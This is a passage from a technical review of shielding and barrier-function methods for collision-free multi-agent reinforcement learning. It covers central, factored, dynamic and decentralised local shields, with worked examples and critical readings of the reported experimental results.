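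Two related methods relax the assumptions about motion. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the single-robot method to motion with random effects. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a range of uncertainty to each prediction. A state counts as recoverable if the backup policy can recover within that range. The guarantee then holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

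Zhang and colleagues tested their shield with three or four robots and three or four obstacles. They trained the policies with MADDPG, a deep-learning algorithm that gives each agent its own policy but uses information about all the agents during training. They turned the shield on only after training, so the experiment did not test whether it keeps agents safe while they learn.

With four robots, four obstacles and no shield, a robot completed an episode without a collision less than half the time, even though training had penalised collisions. Both shields prevented every collision in 500 episodes. The selective shield got robots to their goals far more often than the one that stopped the whole team, in many cases about ten times as often. Its success rate was close to that of the unshielded policies with three robots but well below it with four, probably because the robots got in each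 other's way more often and spent more time braking.

### A central shield for agents in training

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shielding to the training of several agents in 2021. They computed their central shield from a safety game over the agents' joint actions. As in the single-agent case, they used a coarse model of the environment. For a team of rescue robots, this could be a rough terrain map made from low-resolution satellite images, and the robots would still have to learn everything else about the terrain.

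At each time step, the agents propose a joint action. If it leads outside the winning region, the shield replaces it with a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues thus give minimal interference a second meaning for teams. This rule applies the counting cost of Bharadwaj and colleagues to a single step, with no planning for later steps and no fairness rule.

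They illustrate the method with a corridor of six cells. A blue agent stands in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. Reaching cell 1 or cell 6 earns 10 points, and a collision costs 1. The shield does not track both positions, only the distance d, the blue agent's cell number minus the orange agent's. This reduces 36 pairs of positions to 11 distances. The agents start at d = −1, where three of the nine joint actions are unsafe:

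| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue moves left** | safe | safe | safe |
| **Blue stays** | collision | safe | safe |
| **Blue moves right** | collision | collision | safe |

The safety property forbids d = 0 at all times, as well as these three joint actions at d = −1 and their mirror images at d = 1. A rule against d = 0 alone would miss the joint action in which blue moves right and orange moves left. The two collide as they swap places, but d goes from −1 to 1 without being 0.

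Suppose blue tries to stay and orange tries to move left. The shield in the example makes orange stay too. The table contains two other safe joint actions that change only one agent's action. Orange could move right, or blue could move left and make room. The rule of changing the fewest agents does not determine which of these three the shield uses.

The rule can also lead to a surprising correction, because it is based only on how many agents the shield corrects, not on how much their actions change. If blue moves right and orange moves left, making both stay would change two actions, and stopping only one would let the other run into it. The only safe joint actions that change a single agent's action have both move left or both move right. The shield would therefore have to send one agent backwards, although having both wait for a step is probably closer to what they were trying to do.

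All of this applies only in the middle of the corridor. If blue is in cell 1 and both agents move left, the wall blocks blue and orange runs into it. A model that tracks only the distance does not include the positions of the walls, so it has to treat a blocked move as possible everywhere. The shield would then forbid "both move left" in the middle of the corridor as well. A more detailed model would avoid this but would need more states.

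After a correction, the agents receive the rewards for the joint action the shield executed. Each agent whose action the shield changed also receives a fixed penalty, which is 1 point in the corridor. Melcer and colleagues later trained their agents twice on each corrected step, once on the executed action and once on the blocked action with a penalty added.

In a team, such a penalty depends on what the others do. Orange can move left without penalty if blue also moves left, but is penalized if blue stays and the shield corrects orange. The penalty also depends on how the shield breaks ties. If the shield had moved blue out of the way instead, blue would have been penalized for a conflict that orange caused. If a shield always resolves ties against the same agent, that agent could learn to give way, which may or may not be good for the team.

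### One shield for each region

To handle larger teams, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the map into regions and computed a factored shield for each. Each shield covers the agents currently in its region, so agents switch shields as they move between regions.

This makes the games much smaller. Four robots on a grid of 100 cells have about 94 million possible joint positions, even if no two may share a cell. For a block of 3 by 3 cells, each robot is either in one of the nine cells or somewhere outside, so there are only 5,509 arrangements. Adding blocks makes the map larger but doesn't enlarge any single shield.

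The difficulty is at the borders, where two shields have to agree about the same agent. In the corridor, one shield guards cells 1 to 3 and another guards cells 4 to 6. At each time step, the method goes through three phases:

1. It assigns each agent to the shield for its current region. If the agent's action would take it across a border, the method also assigns it to the shield for the next region. The move becomes a request to leave the first region and a request to join the second.
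2. Each shield checks the actions and requests in its own region and replaces any unsafe one with a default safe action, which in the corridor is to stay.
3. The method compares the results. An agent crosses the border only if both shields have approved. If either has refused, the agent takes the default action and receives a penalty.

Suppose blue stays in cell 3 and orange wants to move there from cell 4. The right-hand shield allows orange to leave, but the left-hand shield blocks it from entering because cell 3 is occupied. Orange therefore stays in cell 4.

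The right-hand shield has to allow for this, because a third agent that had moved from cell 5 into cell 4, expecting orange to leave, would have hit orange. Since any agent trying to leave a cell may have to stay, each shield keeps other agents out of that cell until the first has gone. This also prevents two agents from swapping places across a border. If blue and orange try to exchange cells 3 and 4, each shield refuses the incoming agent because its own agent may have to stay.

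ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove safety case by case. If no agent crosses a border, each shield chooses a safe joint action for its own region, and these actions are safe together. If both shields allow an agent to cross, the move is safe in both regions. If the new region's shield blocks the move, the agent stays where it is, which the old region's shield has already accounted for. If the old region's shield stops an agent from leaving, the new region has one agent fewer than its shield planned for, which cannot cause a collision there.

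The proof works for requirements that a designer can check one region at a time, such as avoiding collisions. "At most two robots may move at once anywhere on the map" is also a safety property, but a shield for a single region cannot enforce it because it depends on the robots in every region. The method also needs a default action that is safe at any border. Staying in place works for a robot on a grid, but not for a car at speed, which cannot stop in a single step.

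The shields also depend on one another. At every step, something has to collect the agents' intended actions, compare the decisions of neighbouring shields and send back the result before any agent moves. Melcer and colleagues point out that both the central and the factored version assume instantaneous communication with a central coordinator, which many real teams do not have.

Each factored shield can handle only a fixed maximum number of agents, because the designer computes it in advance. It must also work for any combination of agents that might enter its region, since the designer can't know beforehand which ones will. Factoring helps only if the agents spread out. If the whole team may gather in one region, that region's shield must account for all of them at once. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that factored shields scale significantly better only when very few agents ever interact.

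ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided their maps by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automatic division to future work. Smaller regions produce smaller games but also more borders for agents to cross.

### Safety without a loss of reward?

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on four grid maps with two agents. Each agent lost 1 point for a move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and gained 100 for reaching its own target. Most of the agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which agents act independently until it detects a conflict between them. The factored shields guarded blocks of 3 by 3 cells. For comparison, another pair of agents learned entirely independently and without a shield.

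After 1,000 training episodes, they evaluated the agents for 10 episodes and averaged the results over 10 runs. The table gives the average reward, with the number of steps in brackets.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Independent learners, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, central shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | −10.20 (30.35) | 89.53 (8.66) | 93.85 (7.03) | 93.74 (7.31) |
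| Pentagon | 10 | −19.17 (46.58) | 88.96 (10.96) | 88.44 (12.08) | 84.88 (13.20) |
| MIT | 18 | 77.33 (20.84) | 30.38 (42.93) | 73.94 (28.38) | 37.96 (29.96) |
| SUNY | 10 | −160.18 (34.80) | 84.78 (13.97) | 88.44 (11.97) | 83.77 (14.02) |

The shielded agents never collided, while CQ-learning without a shield had a few collisions on every map. The paper concludes that shields guarantee safety without compromising convergence or the quality of the learned policies.

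The table mostly supports this for the central shield, which raised the reward of CQ-learning on three maps and lowered it slightly on the fourth. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. For factored shields, the claim holds only on average. Agents with factored shields averaged 75.1 points over the four maps, close to the 73.4 of unshielded CQ-learning but well below the 86.2 of the central shield. On Pentagon and SUNY, they scored lower than unshielded CQ-learning.

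The largest gap is on the MIT map, where agents earned 37.96 with factored shields and 73.94 with the central shield. Delays at region borders, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues mention as one reason factored shields can lead to worse policies, explain little of this 36-point difference. The agents needed only 1.6 more steps with factored shields, and each step subtracts 1 point. Agents may have hit more walls, or the totals may include the penalties for corrections.

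The independent learners did better on the MIT map than any of the others, including CQ-learning with shields. They earned 77.33, had no collisions during evaluation and took the fewest steps. But they had no safety guarantee, and they collided often on the other three maps, with an average of 72.6 recorded collisions on SUNY, so a designer could not have known in advance that they would work on MIT.

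ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could run CQ-learning with only two agents on these four maps, so they tested whether factored shields scale on two navigation tasks with four agents. In these tasks, called cross and antipodal, the agents have to reach assigned positions without colliding. The original environment is continuous, but they restricted positions to multiples of 0.1 so that they could compute shields for regions of 5 by 5 positions. The agents learned with MADDPG for 20,000 episodes, again in 10 runs.

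| Task | Collisions during training, no shield | Collisions during training, factored shields |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 207.20 | 0 |
| Antipodal | 14,419.20 | 0 |

Without shields, the agents collided about once every 97 episodes in the cross task and about 0.7 times per episode in the antipodal task. This is the strongest result in the paper because it covers accidents during training and a team too large for the central shield. All the paper's shields took less than two minutes to compute.

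Rewards were similar with and without shields in the cross task, but unshielded agents earned more in the antipodal task. The reward function may partly explain this, since it subtracts only 1 point for a collision and otherwise depends on how close the agents are to their targets. An agent that pushes through a crowd can therefore score better than one that waits, so the policies with the higher reward were not necessarily worth using. Still, the result contradicts the general claim that shields left the quality of learned policies unchanged.

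Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested factored shields on grid maps with four agents. The agents again avoided collisions, but they got stuck near the borders between regions. When one agent tries to leave a region and another wants to move into the cell it is vacating, the shield has to block the second agent because it cannot determine whether the first will be allowed into the next region. The shield would allow the same pair of moves in the middle of a region.

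Agents with factored shields needed more steps and received less reward than agents whose shields merged when the agents came close together and split when they moved apart. Xiao and colleagues also could not use factored shields in a continuous environment without boundaries, because it had no finite map to divide into regions beforehand.

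## Enforcing safety only among nearby agents, 2017 to 2026

A factored shield covers a fixed part of the map, so two neighbouring agents can end up under different shields because a border runs between them. Other methods group agents by distance. On a grid where each robot moves at most one cell per step, two robots more than 2k cells apart cannot meet within k steps, so a shield can ignore one of them when it checks the other over that period. If 50 robots are spread out so that no more than three are ever close together, the largest check covers three robots. Nearby robots can exchange planned paths, share a temporary shield, or limit how fast they approach each other.

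### Exchanging planned paths

In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave each agent its own shield, called an enforcer. Each enforcer can change only its own agent's path and computes a correction only when the agents' plans conflict. The journal version followed in 2021.

In the method of Raju and colleagues, two agents can communicate if they are within d cells of each other, or if they are connected by a chain of agents, each within d cells of the next. Agents that can communicate form a group, and each knows the next ℓ moves of all the others in it. The method enforces only local safety properties, which hold for the whole team whenever they hold within every group. Raju and colleagues accept this restriction because guaranteeing safety without global information is undecidable in general.

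Every agent has a different priority. When the plans in a group conflict, the agent with the lowest priority among those involved looks for a new path first:

1. Its enforcer builds a graph in which each node is a cell at a particular time step. The graph extends k steps beyond the agent's planned arrival.
2. The enforcer blocks every node that an agent of higher priority will occupy.
3. It searches for a path to the agent's original destination and sends the result to the group.

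If a conflict remains, the agent with the next-lowest priority does the same.

In the paper's example, a blue agent plans to move three cells left and a green agent three cells down. They would be in the same cell after two steps. Blue has the lower priority, so it goes left, up, left, left and down, and arrives after five steps instead of three. Waiting for one step would have delayed it less, but the agents in this example cannot wait.

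Sometimes no such path exists. The enforcer then looks for a single safe move. If there is none, it finds the shortest route to a free cell and makes every agent along that route move one cell toward it. Only the agent with the highest priority is exempt. In one simulation, nine agents filled a 3-by-3 square and the middle one had to get out. Once it had the highest priority, the agents in its way moved aside.

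With fixed priorities, the lowest-priority agent might have to give way forever. Raju and colleagues therefore make an agent that has reached its destination yield to any agent it has met that is still on its way. When both have arrived, the two start again as equals. Every agent eventually gets the highest priority, and none deviates from its plan for more than n²ℓ steps, where n is the number of agents and ℓ is the number of upcoming moves each agent shares. For 50 agents that share their next 10 moves, the bound is 25,000 steps. This is too high to be a useful estimate of the actual delay, but it rules out livelock, which the safety proof of an ordinary shield does not.

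The proof assumes that the map is known and fixed and that moves always have the intended effect. Agents must be able to wait, and no single connection may be the only link between two parts of the map. This last condition excludes the narrow doorway and the six-cell corridor from the earlier examples, the places where robots most easily block each other. Brorholt and colleagues also criticise the assumption that communication is immediate.

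The collision rule in the main experiments also fails to prevent two agents from swapping cells between steps. It only forbids them from being in the same cell at the same time. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had to exclude swaps separately. In a more realistic simulation with eight agents, Raju and colleagues required agents to stay at least two cells apart, which also prevents swaps.

They measured how long the enforcers took to resolve a detected collision:

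| Agents | Grid | Shared moves ℓ | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 3 | 5 | 0.092 s | 0.276 s |
| 3 | 50 × 50 | 5 | 0.092 s | 0.276 s |
| 20 | 50 × 50 | 5 | 0.42 s | 8.4 s |
| 50 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 1.67 s | 83.5 s |
| 60 | 50 × 50 | 10 | 1.7 s | 102 s |

The size of the map makes no difference, whereas the central game for 30 agents on the largest grid would have about 10²⁸² states. In the worst case, all the agents interfere with one another and must replan in turn. Fifty robots would then have to stop for more than a minute, which would make training very slow if it happened often.

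The agents in these experiments followed given paths and did not learn. A learning agent usually chooses one action at a time, so it would have to predict its own next ℓ actions before it could share them. If it then chose an action it had not predicted, the group would have to check the plans again.

### Shields that merge and split

The dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues don't need planned paths. At each time step, the method sorts the agents into groups, for example by position. A group whose members haven't changed keeps its shield until the shield expires. The method computes a new shield if the members have changed or if an agent is about to leave the area its shield covers. The shields then check their groups in parallel, replace unsafe joint actions with safe ones and penalise the agents whose actions they changed.

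Agents that come close to each other share one shield until they move apart, so they avoid the standstills that factored shields cause at region borders. But if the whole team gathers in one place, the shared shield becomes a central shield and requires just as much computation.

Computing shields during operation is practical only because each one covers a limited number of future steps. Xiao and colleagues add a step counter to the usual safety game, and the agents win if they avoid a violation until the counter reaches k. The game needs to include only the states that the agents can reach within k steps. On an open grid, an agent can reach at most 25 cells in three steps, so two agents have at most 625 pairs of positions. A shield for an entire 50-by-50 grid would have to include 6.25 million pairs.

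Xiao and colleagues tested larger teams in a continuous environment where agents have momentum and need more room to brake at higher speeds. In the "spread" task, the agents cooperate to reach their targets. In the "adversary" task, some agents try to reach a target while others mislead them. All agents learned with MADDPG, and the table gives averages over ten test runs. The barrier-function filter limits how quickly agents may approach each other.

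| Task | Agents | Collisions with penalties only | Collisions with dynamic shields | Reward with dynamic shields | Reward with barrier-function filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | 1.3 | 0 | −77 | −75 |
| Spread | 8 | 10.0 | 0 | −112 | −118 |
| Spread | 12 | 38.2 | 0 | −129 | −138 |
| Adversary | 4 | 1.1 | 0 | −25 | −23 |
| Adversary | 8 | 6.8 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Adversary | 12 | 43.5 | 0 | 21 | 18 |

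The barrier-function filter also prevented every collision. Xiao and colleagues conclude from the rewards that their shields interfere less as the team grows. The average rewards support this only weakly, because the largest difference is 9 points and the paper reports a spread of about 10 points around each of the two averages.

The dynamics were known in these tests. In another experiment, the agents first explored the environment and trained a small neural network to predict an agent's next position from its position, velocity and action. The shields then used this network as their world model. The safety rate, presumably the share of steps without a collision, fell by no more than 5% when the team grew from four agents to eight, and stayed above 90%.

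A rate of 90% would still allow a collision in one step out of ten. The learned model may not be the only cause, because Xiao and colleagues also removed the braking action for this experiment. They say the guarantee holds with high probability when the model is learned, but they do not address how prediction errors accumulate, which is needed to calculate that probability.

### Does a short lookahead keep agents safe?

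Xiao and colleagues state as a proposition that agents under dynamic shields are safe at every time step. In the proof, they note that a shield always covers each agent for at least the next k steps, then reuse the correctness argument for a central shield. Brorholt and colleagues object that a k-step lookahead does not guarantee safety forever.

The car driving towards a wall shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose the shield looks two moves ahead and stays in use for two moves. A car at distance 5 and speed 2 can keep its speed twice, which takes it to distance 3 and then to distance 1. Neither move crashes the car, so the shield allows both. But the car is now in the losing state at distance 1 and speed 2, so the next shield has no safe action to allow.

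A longer lookahead doesn't solve the problem if the shield stays in use for the whole period, because the shield always checks just one move ahead for its last decision. With a three-move shield, a car that starts at distance 7 reaches the same losing state. Recomputing the two-move shield after every move keeps this car safe forever, because the shield then rejects any move into the losing state.

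The objection therefore holds for the general proposition. The proof also needs every new shield to start in the winning region. This condition holds on the grid maps because, from any collision-free arrangement, the whole team can remain safe by staying in place.

In the continuous environment, whether the condition holds depends on how far ahead the shield looks relative to the agents' braking time, and on how often the method recomputes the shield. No collisions occurred in the tests, which suggests that the settings were adequate, but the proof does not establish this. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in MAMPS by accepting a step only if all the robots could still brake safely afterwards. A dynamic shield could apply the same test to the last state in its lookahead.

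### Limiting how fast robots approach each other

A safety game needs a finite list of states, but real robots move continuously. Control engineers often use a barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is non-negative where the system is safe, and the controller has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The condition limits how quickly h may fall. With α = 1, h may fall at a rate of at most 2 when it is 2, and at a rate of at most 0.1 when it is 0.1. At zero it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a system that starts with h at zero or above never leaves the safe set.

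The designer has to find a function h for which some available action always satisfies the condition. The states where h is non-negative then lie within the winning region but may not include all of it.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, applied this to teams of wheeled robots. Their filter takes the action ûᵢ that each robot's controller proposes and looks for the closest set of safe actions:

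minimise Σ‖uᵢ − ûᵢ‖², subject to the barrier condition for every pair of robots.

This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares and the conditions are linear in the actions. A computer can solve it while the robots are moving. If the proposed actions are already safe, the filter leaves them unchanged. Wang and colleagues used hand-written controllers, but the proposed actions can also come from a learned policy, as in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

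Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a line, and each can set its speed directly. Let h be the spare gap, which is the distance between them minus the safety distance they must keep. If h is 2 metres and α is 1 per second, the condition becomes

u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2,

where u₁ and u₂ are the speeds at which the robots approach each other. A central filter can use any combination that satisfies this. If robot 1 is parked, robot 2 may drive at 2 metres per second.

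Two separate filters need the limit divided between them beforehand. If each robot gets half, neither may drive faster than 1 metre per second towards the other, so even when robot 1 is parked, robot 2 can drive at only half the speed a central filter would allow. The two limits form an action rectangle for continuous actions, which, as at the doorway, leaves out some safe combinations.

If each filter instead ignores the other robot and allows a speed of 2 metres per second, the robots can approach each other at 4 metres per second, twice the limit. They would not collide if they could change speed instantly and the filters updated continuously, because the gap would shrink faster but never reach zero. Real robots, however, need time to brake. If each can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, they need 1 metre to stop from a closing speed of 2 metres per second but 4 metres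 to stop from a closing speed of 4, and they are only 2 metres apart.

Wang and colleagues therefore include the braking distance in the barrier function. For robots i and j with maximum accelerations aᵢ and aⱼ, a distance r between them and a safety distance D, they use

hᵢⱼ = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(r − D)) − closing speed.

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the two robots can still stop in time if both brake as hard as possible. In the example, it is about 2.8 metres per second. Movement around each other does not count, because only the closing speed can lead to a collision. Wang and colleagues also replace αh with γh³, where γ is a positive constant. This lets robots approach each other more freely when they have plenty of room and restricts them more as h nears zero.

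### Dividing the work of avoiding a collision

An equal division makes little sense for a small, agile robot and a heavy one that brakes slowly. In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), Wang and colleagues give robot i the share aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) of each pair's constraint, where aᵢ is the robot's acceleration limit. They tested this with three small robots that could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and a large one limited to 0.5. In a pair with the large robot, a small one takes four fifths of the constraint.

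The paper describes three ways to apply these shares. One divides the rate at which hᵢⱼ may fall, so each robot limits how much its own motion reduces h. Another divides the limit on the two robots' accelerations. The third combines elements of both and does not require a robot to be told its neighbour's maximum acceleration. The robot starts with the lowest plausible value and raises its estimate if it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. The robots stay safe as long as they do not overestimate each other's maximum acceleration. In all three versions, the two shares add up to the original constraint, so the pair is safe if both filters satisfy their shares.

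The robots can also use different values of γ. One with a high γ keeps driving towards its goal while the other moves around it, so a designer can set priorities without having the robots negotiate. Wang and colleagues prove that the pair remains safe, because the two values act like a weighted average.

Even in a very large team, each robot only has to consider others within a certain radius, which depends on their top speeds and how hard they can brake. In a simulation where every robot had a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, a small robot and a large one driving straight at each other would need 0.4 metres to stop. The radius also includes the safety distance and a margin that depends on γ.

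In the physical experiment, the four robots swapped places across a rectangle without colliding. The large robot kept going while the small ones turned aside, and they continued to their goals once it had almost reached its own. A motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions, so the experiment did not test whether the method works with their onboard sensors.

### When the constraints conflict

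A robot with several neighbours has to satisfy a constraint for each of them, and sometimes no action satisfies them all. Suppose robot B stands still between A and C, with a spare gap of 1 metre on each side. A and C drive towards B at 2 metres per second, and each robot can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared.

Each pair is just within its limit, since √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2. But A needs 2 metres to stop on its own and has only 1. B has to accelerate as hard as it can towards C to stay clear of A, and just as hard towards A to stay clear of C. It can't do both, so the quadratic program has no solution. Even if A and C brake immediately, they will come too close to B.

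The pairwise barrier functions treat this state as safe because each one covers only two robots. A safety game for all three would have excluded the state from its winning region, so the robots would never have entered it. Checking pairs avoids the exponential growth of the central game, but it can miss dangers that involve three or more robots.

The risk grows with the number of neighbours. A team of 10 robots has 45 pairs and a team of 50 has 1,225, although at any moment most pairs are too far apart to matter. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2016. Their barrier condition pushes robots back towards the safe set after a violation, but a collision may happen first.

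In 2017, they added emergency braking for situations in which the program has no solution, and they argue that the robots can always avoid a collision by braking. This works only if the robots start braking early enough, and in the example with A, B and C it is already too late. A filter that relies on braking must therefore keep the robots farther apart than the pairwise limits require, which makes it less permissive.

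Wang and colleagues found that safe robots with conflicting goals sometimes got stuck in a deadlock. In 2017 they added a method that detects deadlocks and nudges all the robots according to the same rule, like a rule of the road.

### Learning the barrier function

Finding a suitable barrier function by hand can be extremely difficult for robots with complicated motion. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, instead trained two neural networks together, one to control the robot and one to serve as its barrier function hᵢ. Both take the robot's own state and its neighbours' states as input.

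The barrier function must be non-negative in every starting state and negative in every dangerous state. Wherever it is non-negative, it must fall no faster than the limit allows. During training, the robots move around in a simulation, and the networks receive a penalty for each sampled state that violates one of these three conditions or satisfies it by less than 0.01.

Whether a robot meets the limit on dhᵢ/dt depends on its neighbours' motion as well as its own, so it cannot guarantee this alone, and the training has to make the policies compatible. Qin and colleagues prove that if every robot starts where its barrier function is non-negative and all of them always meet the conditions, no two robots ever collide. The result requires no central controller and holds for teams of any size.

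The networks accept any number of neighbours in any order, so robots can use them in teams of a different size from the training team. Qin and colleagues trained the networks with 8 robots and used them with up to 1,024, a limit they attribute to the laptop that ran the experiments. They report low collision rates. During use, an extra step adjusts each action to satisfy the barrier condition as far as possible.

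The proof would guarantee safety only if the trained networks met its conditions in every state, and training checks only a sample of states. Qin and colleagues also give a statistical bound for new situations, but only for those drawn from the same distribution as the training data. That distribution can change when the robots use their learned policies, because their actions determine which situations they encounter. Qin and colleagues reduce this problem by repeatedly collecting data with the latest policy, and argue that the change in distribution becomes negligible by the end of training. That argument is harder to apply to 1,024 robots when training involved only 8, because a robot in a larger crowd may face arrangements of neighbours it never saw in training.

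Later researchers continued to use learned, local barrier functions. Zhang, Garg and Fan (*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-Avoidance Multi-Agent Control*, 2023) applied them to graphs in which each robot is a node linked to nearby robots. *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation* (2024) addresses robots with limited control forces, for which pairwise constraints can become impossible to satisfy.

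Brorholt and colleagues say that the method of Qin and colleagues, like any reward engineering, encourages safety but does not guarantee it. They are right that low measured collision rates are not a guarantee, but training also produces an explicit barrier function, which training on an ordinary reward does not. If someone could verify that the two networks meet the three conditions in every state, the theorem would apply and the robots would be provably safe. For a large team, this would mean checking every arrangement of neighbours that a robot might encounter, including the crowded ones in which no safe action may exist.

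## Local shields that need no communication, 2022 to 2026

Central and factored shields work only if the agents can communicate at every step. In 2022, Melcer and colleagues removed this requirement by computing a central shield in advance and splitting it into local shields, one for each agent, that work without communication. Melcer (2025) argues in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that even agents that can usually communicate need a safe fallback policy that works without communication, because radio interference or a hardware fault can cut them off.

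### Splitting a central shield

The agents' lists of allowed actions must form a safe action rectangle, meaning that every combination of one action from each list is safe. The agents must also agree on which state the shield is in, which was the difficulty in the valve example.

The 2022 method assumes that all agents receive the same safety-relevant information, which the paper calls a label. In a collision-avoidance task, the label can be the agents' relative position. For each state of the central shield and each label that can occur in it, the method draws up the lists as follows:

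1. Pick any joint action that the central shield allows, and put each agent's part of it on that agent's list.
2. Go through the agents in some order and try each agent's remaining actions one at a time.
3. For each of these actions, form every joint action it would create with the actions already on the other agents' lists.
4. Add the action if the central shield allows all of these joint actions and the next label would still tell every agent which state the shield is in. Otherwise reject it.

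A correct central shield always allows at least one joint action, so the method has a safe joint action to start from. Stopping after the first step would give safe local shields, but the agents would have no choice of action and therefore nothing to learn.

Suppose the method starts from (0,0) at the doorway, where only (1,1) is unsafe, and considers robot 1 first. Adding "go" to robot 1's list creates (1,0), which is safe, so robot 1 gets the action. Adding "go" to robot 2's list would then create (0,1) and the collision (1,1), so robot 2 doesn't get it. If the method considers robot 2 first, robot 2 gets both actions and robot 1 has to wait.

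| Starting joint action | Considered first | Robot 1's list | Robot 2's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Robot 1 | {0, 1} | {0} |
| (0,0) | Robot 2 | {0} | {0, 1} |
| (1,0) | Either | {0, 1} | {0} |
| (0,1) | Either | {0} | {0, 1} |

From (0,0), the order of turns determines which robot can add "go" to its list. From (1,0), robot 1 already has "go" on its list, so robot 2 can never add it, even if its turn comes first.

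The lists only grow, so an action the method has rejected would still be unsafe or ambiguous at the end, and no single action can be added to the finished lists. The lists may still be much smaller than they could have been. Suppose robot 2 could go through the doorway at five speeds and robot 1 at only one. Starting from (0,0), the method leaves 2 joint actions if it considers robot 1 first and 6 if it considers robot 2 first.

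Melcer and colleagues suggest shuffling the order at random, so a robot that has to wait in one state may have the right of way in another. Melcer compares this to a stop sign, where drivers can cross without talking to each other because they all know in advance who has priority.

### Agreeing on the shield's state

The fourth step can reject an action because it would leave the agents unsure of the shield's state. In an example from the 2022 paper, the joint actions accepted so far can lead to state 2, where the agents see label L1, or to state 3, where they see L2 or L3. Another action of agent 2 could lead to state 4, where they see L1 or L3. The method rejects this action because agents that saw L1 could no longer tell state 2 from state 4.

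The method then turns the completed lists into one state machine per agent. Each machine stores the shield's previous state and the previous label. When the next label arrives, the machine looks up the new state and the agent's list for that state. All the machines receive the same label and use the same table, so they always reach the same state.

If every label occurs in only one state of the central shield, as in the collision shield from the grid experiments, this check never rejects anything. When the central shield also allows a rectangle in every state, the local shields allow exactly the same joint actions as the central one.

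Melcer and colleagues prove that the local shields are always safe and never leave an agent without an action, provided that the environment accepts every joint action in every state. They show why this condition matters with an environment that switches at random between two states with the same label, which the agents can't tell apart. Only the joint action (0,1) is possible in one state and only (1,0) in the other. A central shield can allow both because the environment rules one out. Local shields that allow both must also allow (0,0) and (1,1), which are never possible, so any safe pair of local shields gets stuck in one of the two states.

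### How much freedom the agents lose

Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions. On the grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of these per state and the local version allowed 22.07, or about 95% as many. In a second task, where the agents had momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81, or 96%.

These averages may understate the loss in practice. They give equal weight to every state of the shield, and in most states the two agents are too far apart to collide. The restrictions apply when the agents are close together, which is also when they most need to coordinate. The figures also cover only two agents, and the ten-robot doorway shows that the gap can be much wider in larger teams.

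In the grid experiments, two agents had to swap places on the four maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used, with nearly the same rewards and penalties. The agents learned independently for 2.5 million time steps, in ten runs per setting. The table gives their average rewards and the number of violations by unshielded agents in 100 test episodes; agents with either kind of shield had no violations.

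| Map and starting positions | Central shield | Local shields | No shield | Violations without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| MIT, fixed | 72.0 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Pentagon, fixed | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| SUNY, fixed | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0 |
| ISR, random | 78.6 | 76.1 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| MIT, random | 82.6 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon, random | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
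| SUNY, random | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |

Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shield consistently performs better, because the differences are generally within the margin of error. This conclusion slightly favors the local shields, which scored about 2.5 points lower on average. With random starts on Pentagon and SUNY, they trailed by more than twice the standard error of the difference. When Melcer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 50 runs and a different measure of reward, the gap on SUNY disappeared but the one on Pentagon remained.

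In the momentum task, an agent's action changes its velocity, and the two agents must neither collide nor drift more than 10 cells apart. When the agents could see both positions and velocities, they scored the same with central and local shields. When they could see only positions, they did better with local shields, scoring 80.5 points from random starts, compared with 70.8 with central shields. Unshielded agents scored 33.2 and had 116 violations in 100 episodes. Both kinds of shield kept the agents safe by calculating velocity from the change in position.

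It seems odd that a more restrictive shield would help. Melcer and colleagues later offered one explanation: a central shield may allow an action at one moment and block it at the next for reasons the agent cannot see, which makes the environment look unstable. But the advantage disappeared when they repeated the experiment in 2024. The local shields from the 2022 method scored 26.0 and the central shield 29.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

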